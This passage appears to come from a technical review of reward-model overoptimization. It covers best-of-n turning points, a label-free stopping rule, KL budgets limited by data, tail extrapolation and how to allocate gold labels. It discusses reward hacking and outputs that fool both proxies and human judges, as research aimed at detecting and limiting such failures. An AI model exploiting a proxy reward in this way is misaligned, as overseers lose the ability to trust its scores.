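When the means are 1 apart, the turning point n* is about 2,980 if the spreads differ by 0.25 and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. A small error in measuring the difference in spreads can therefore greatly change the predicted n*. If the true difference is 0.25, overestimating it by 10% gives an n* of about 740, and underestimating it by 10% gives about 19,500. With spreads near 1, reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 10% of its value would require roughly 2,000 labeled right answers and 2,000 labeled wrong ones.

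Yano and colleagues note that n* is roughly the number of draws at which wrong answers catch up, not the exact number that maximizes accuracy. The two numbers can differ greatly. The table shows exact results when half of all answers are right, right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0.

| | Spreads differ by 0.25 | Spreads differ by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
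| n* from the formula | 2,980 | 7 |
| Best number of draws | about 30 | about 5 |
| Accuracy at the best number of draws | 74% | 65% |
| Accuracy at n* | 63% | 64% |
| Draws at which accuracy returns to 50% | about 40,000 | about 60 |

In the first case, someone who stopped at n* would use about 100 times too many draws and lose nearly half the possible gain. Accuracy starts to fall well before the two groups are level, because the lead of right answers over wrong ones is already shrinking. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the peaks in their own simulations, so how far n* is from the peak depends on the settings.

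Their measurements from real reward models give a very wide range of predictions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to competition mathematics problems, the reported means and variances give an n* of about 4 with one reward model and about 1.2 million with another. For Pythia-12B's answers scored by one reward model, the rounded variances are 19 and 20, and the formula gives an n* with over 300 digits. These figures combine many problems, so they don't predict the turning point for any particular problem.

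The formula also depends on the scores being normally distributed. For one of the Skywork reward models, the scores of right answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality in 41% of cases, and those of wrong answers in only 9%. On several datasets, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Their larger variance could then come mostly from very low scores, which have no effect on which answer scores highest. Comparing the upper tails directly would avoid this problem, but it would use far fewer scores.

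### A stopping rule that needs no labels

Correct answers aren't labeled when a system has to choose among candidates, so Yano and colleagues estimate the right and wrong groups from the proxy scores alone. After each new sample, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions and assume that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. If the other group has the larger spread, they compute n* and stop sampling once the number of samples has reached both n* and a minimum of 32.

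The table shows results for four reward models on problems where reward hacking occurs. The peak is the highest accuracy achieved without stopping, across the tested sample sizes from 32 to 8,192.

| Reward model | Peak accuracy | 8,192 samples, no stopping | Same limit, with stopping | Samples saved on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
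| Skywork, 4 billion | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule recovers about a quarter to a half of the accuracy lost after the peak. Over all problems, it changes accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points, so its clearest benefit is saving computation. At an average budget of 1,024 samples, it reaches an accuracy of 33.9%, compared with about 32% for several versions of an earlier stopping rule.

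This is a fairer test than fitting a curve to known results, because the rule uses no labels. But the losses in the table probably overstate how often strong selection fails. Each problem had a fixed pool of 10,000 answers, so the best of 8,192 depends heavily on the few highest-scoring ones. Problems where those few happened to be wrong are also most likely to count as reward hacking.

The assumption that right answers have the higher mean failed in 11% of cases. This failure can do harm only if right answers also have the larger spread, which happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 reduces that share to 0.4%.

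In 71% of cases, right answers had higher scores on average but wrong answers had more spread-out scores, a pattern that implies accuracy will eventually fall. Yet average accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples with all four reward models. The pattern therefore does little to predict whether accuracy will fall at any practical number of samples.

### How much optimization can the data support?

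Aouad and colleagues ask how far a model should move from its starting point if the reward model learned from M comparisons. In their theory, the goal values of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy can choose among the relevant responses using the comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K nats. They prove that the average V can then rise by at most

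σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K, σ√(2K), is the one that applies to any normal quantity.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Goal values are independent, so the data contain no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

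This limit is nearly attainable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank them completely and choose the best relevant one. This is far fewer than M responses, but the logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. Up to constants, the achievable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K).

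When data is the limiting factor, adding more helps only slowly. For example, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget would leave some of the information in the data unused.

Calculating a specific budget from this requires a value for p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to other prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits from K and M are equal at 13.3 nats if p is 1, at 8.7 nats if p is 1%, and at 4.1 nats if p is 0.01%. In best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 1.6 million, 16,000, and 165 draws.

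The theory doesn't predict a turning point. The proxy U in the proof is the posterior mean, the average V of each response given the comparisons. Any policy that chooses using only the prompt and the comparisons therefore has the same average U as average V. Raising average U raises average V, so a larger KL budget can't make the best policy worse. Aouad and colleagues warn that increasing the budget too fast risks overoptimization, but their theorems show only a ceiling. A decline would have to come from differences between a trained reward model and the posterior mean.

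To measure the height of the peak, they trained ten versions of each proxy on increasing amounts of data, adding new prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

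The data clearly support some form of logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square-root form is weaker. Log M fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, while the square-root form fitted significantly better with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels. The theory also assumes that goal values are normally distributed, which is only approximately true, since gold scores were skewed toward low values on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

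The evaluation prompts were new to the reward models, but Aouad and colleagues used gold scores on those same prompts to find the best n. The experiment therefore tests how much the best possible stopping point improves with more data, not whether anyone could have chosen it in advance.

### What a finite sample leaves open

All these methods extrapolate from a sample, but strong selection picks options that small samples rarely contain. The best of 1,000 draws comes from the top 0.1% of the base distribution 63% of the time, yet a random sample of 1,000 options contains only one such option on average, and often none.

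Suppose someone has measured V accurately for 99.9% of options but knows nothing about the top 0.1%. If V lies between 0 and 1, the average V of the best of 10 draws is uncertain by only 0.01, but the uncertainty rises to 0.10 for the best of 100 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000. As a rough guide, N random labels are useful for predicting the result of selecting the best of N/10, but of little use for predicting the result of selecting the best of N.

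Statisticians can extrapolate the tail of a distribution beyond the data if they assume it keeps the same shape. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this approach to predict how risks grow with the number of queries a model receives. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behavior, then extrapolates to more queries than anyone could test. The paper suggests checking whether the test queries capture the tail and updating the forecast as new evidence arrives. Applying this approach to Goodhart's law would mean extrapolating how V varies with U, and that relationship might change abruptly if a different kind of option dominates at higher scores.

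Proxy scores are easy to compute, so someone could measure the tail of U with millions of samples, but they couldn't tell from those scores whether the tail comes from V or from the error. Let A be a quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), let B be an independent standard normal quantity, and let U = A + B. The distribution of U is the same whether V is A and the error is B or the other way around, but options that score above 100 have an average V of about 150 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

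A light-tailed proxy is more informative, provided that the error is independent of V. Suppose V is at least −c for 90% of options. An error above x then gives a score above x − c at least 90% of the time, so

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x − c)/0.9.

The upper tail of an independent error therefore can't be much heavier than the proxy's. But this inequality can fail if the error depends on V, because very large errors might occur only on very bad options, giving them ordinary proxy scores.

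This limits what we can conclude from the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found using tools such as the Hill estimator. If the error depends on V, as they suspect, the tail of U doesn't determine what happens to V.

### Where should the goal labels go?

Accurate labels matter most for high-scoring outputs, where random sampling provides the fewest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula for how errors in the proxy affect the tradeoff between quality and KL divergence, and finds that errors about the best outputs matter far more than errors about poor ones. If a proxy is wrong only in the high-reward region, quality can be acceptable at a small KL divergence, then collapse as the divergence grows.

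A practical response is to score many options with the proxy and use the goal labels on those with high scores. For the earlier proxy that measures V perfectly except for noisy scores on a band of bad options, the average V is 1.57 among the top 2.9% of options by proxy score and 0.53 among the top 0.34%. With 100 labels from each group, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.27, so the decline would almost certainly be visible. Finding 100 options in the top 0.34% takes about 30,000 proxy scores. If the 200 labels were used on random options instead, fewer than one on average would come from the top 0.34%.

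Labels from several ranges of proxy rank can also be combined to forecast the result of best-of-n. The best of 1,000 draws has a 63% chance of coming from the top 0.1% and a 37% chance of coming from the next 0.9%. If V is either right or wrong, 100 labels from each range are enough to estimate the accuracy of best-of-1,000 with a standard error of at most 3.7 percentage points. Getting 100 options in the top 0.1% requires scoring about 100,000 options with the proxy. The same labels, weighted by how common each range is, could also provide the goal scores that HedgeTune needs.

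In this way, someone planning to use best-of-100 could check what best-of-1,000 would do and find a decline before reaching it. The labels have to be accurate enough, which is hardest to ensure for very high scorers because they may include outputs that fool human judges as well as the proxy.

The method is less useful for reinforcement learning, because even a very large sample from the starting model may contain none of the outputs the model learns to produce. Developers would have to keep labeling high-scoring outputs during training, which can reveal a decline soon after it starts but gives much less advance warning.
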